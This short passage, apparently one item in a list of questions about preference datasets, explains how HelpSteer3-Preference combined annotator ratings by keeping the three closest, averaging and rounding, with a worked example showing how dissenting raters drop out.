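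4. **How did the developer combine the labels?** In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five people rate a pair −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where positive numbers favour A. The average of all five is 0.2, which rounds to a tie. The three closest ratings are 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset records a 2 in favour of A and leaves out the two people who preferred B.
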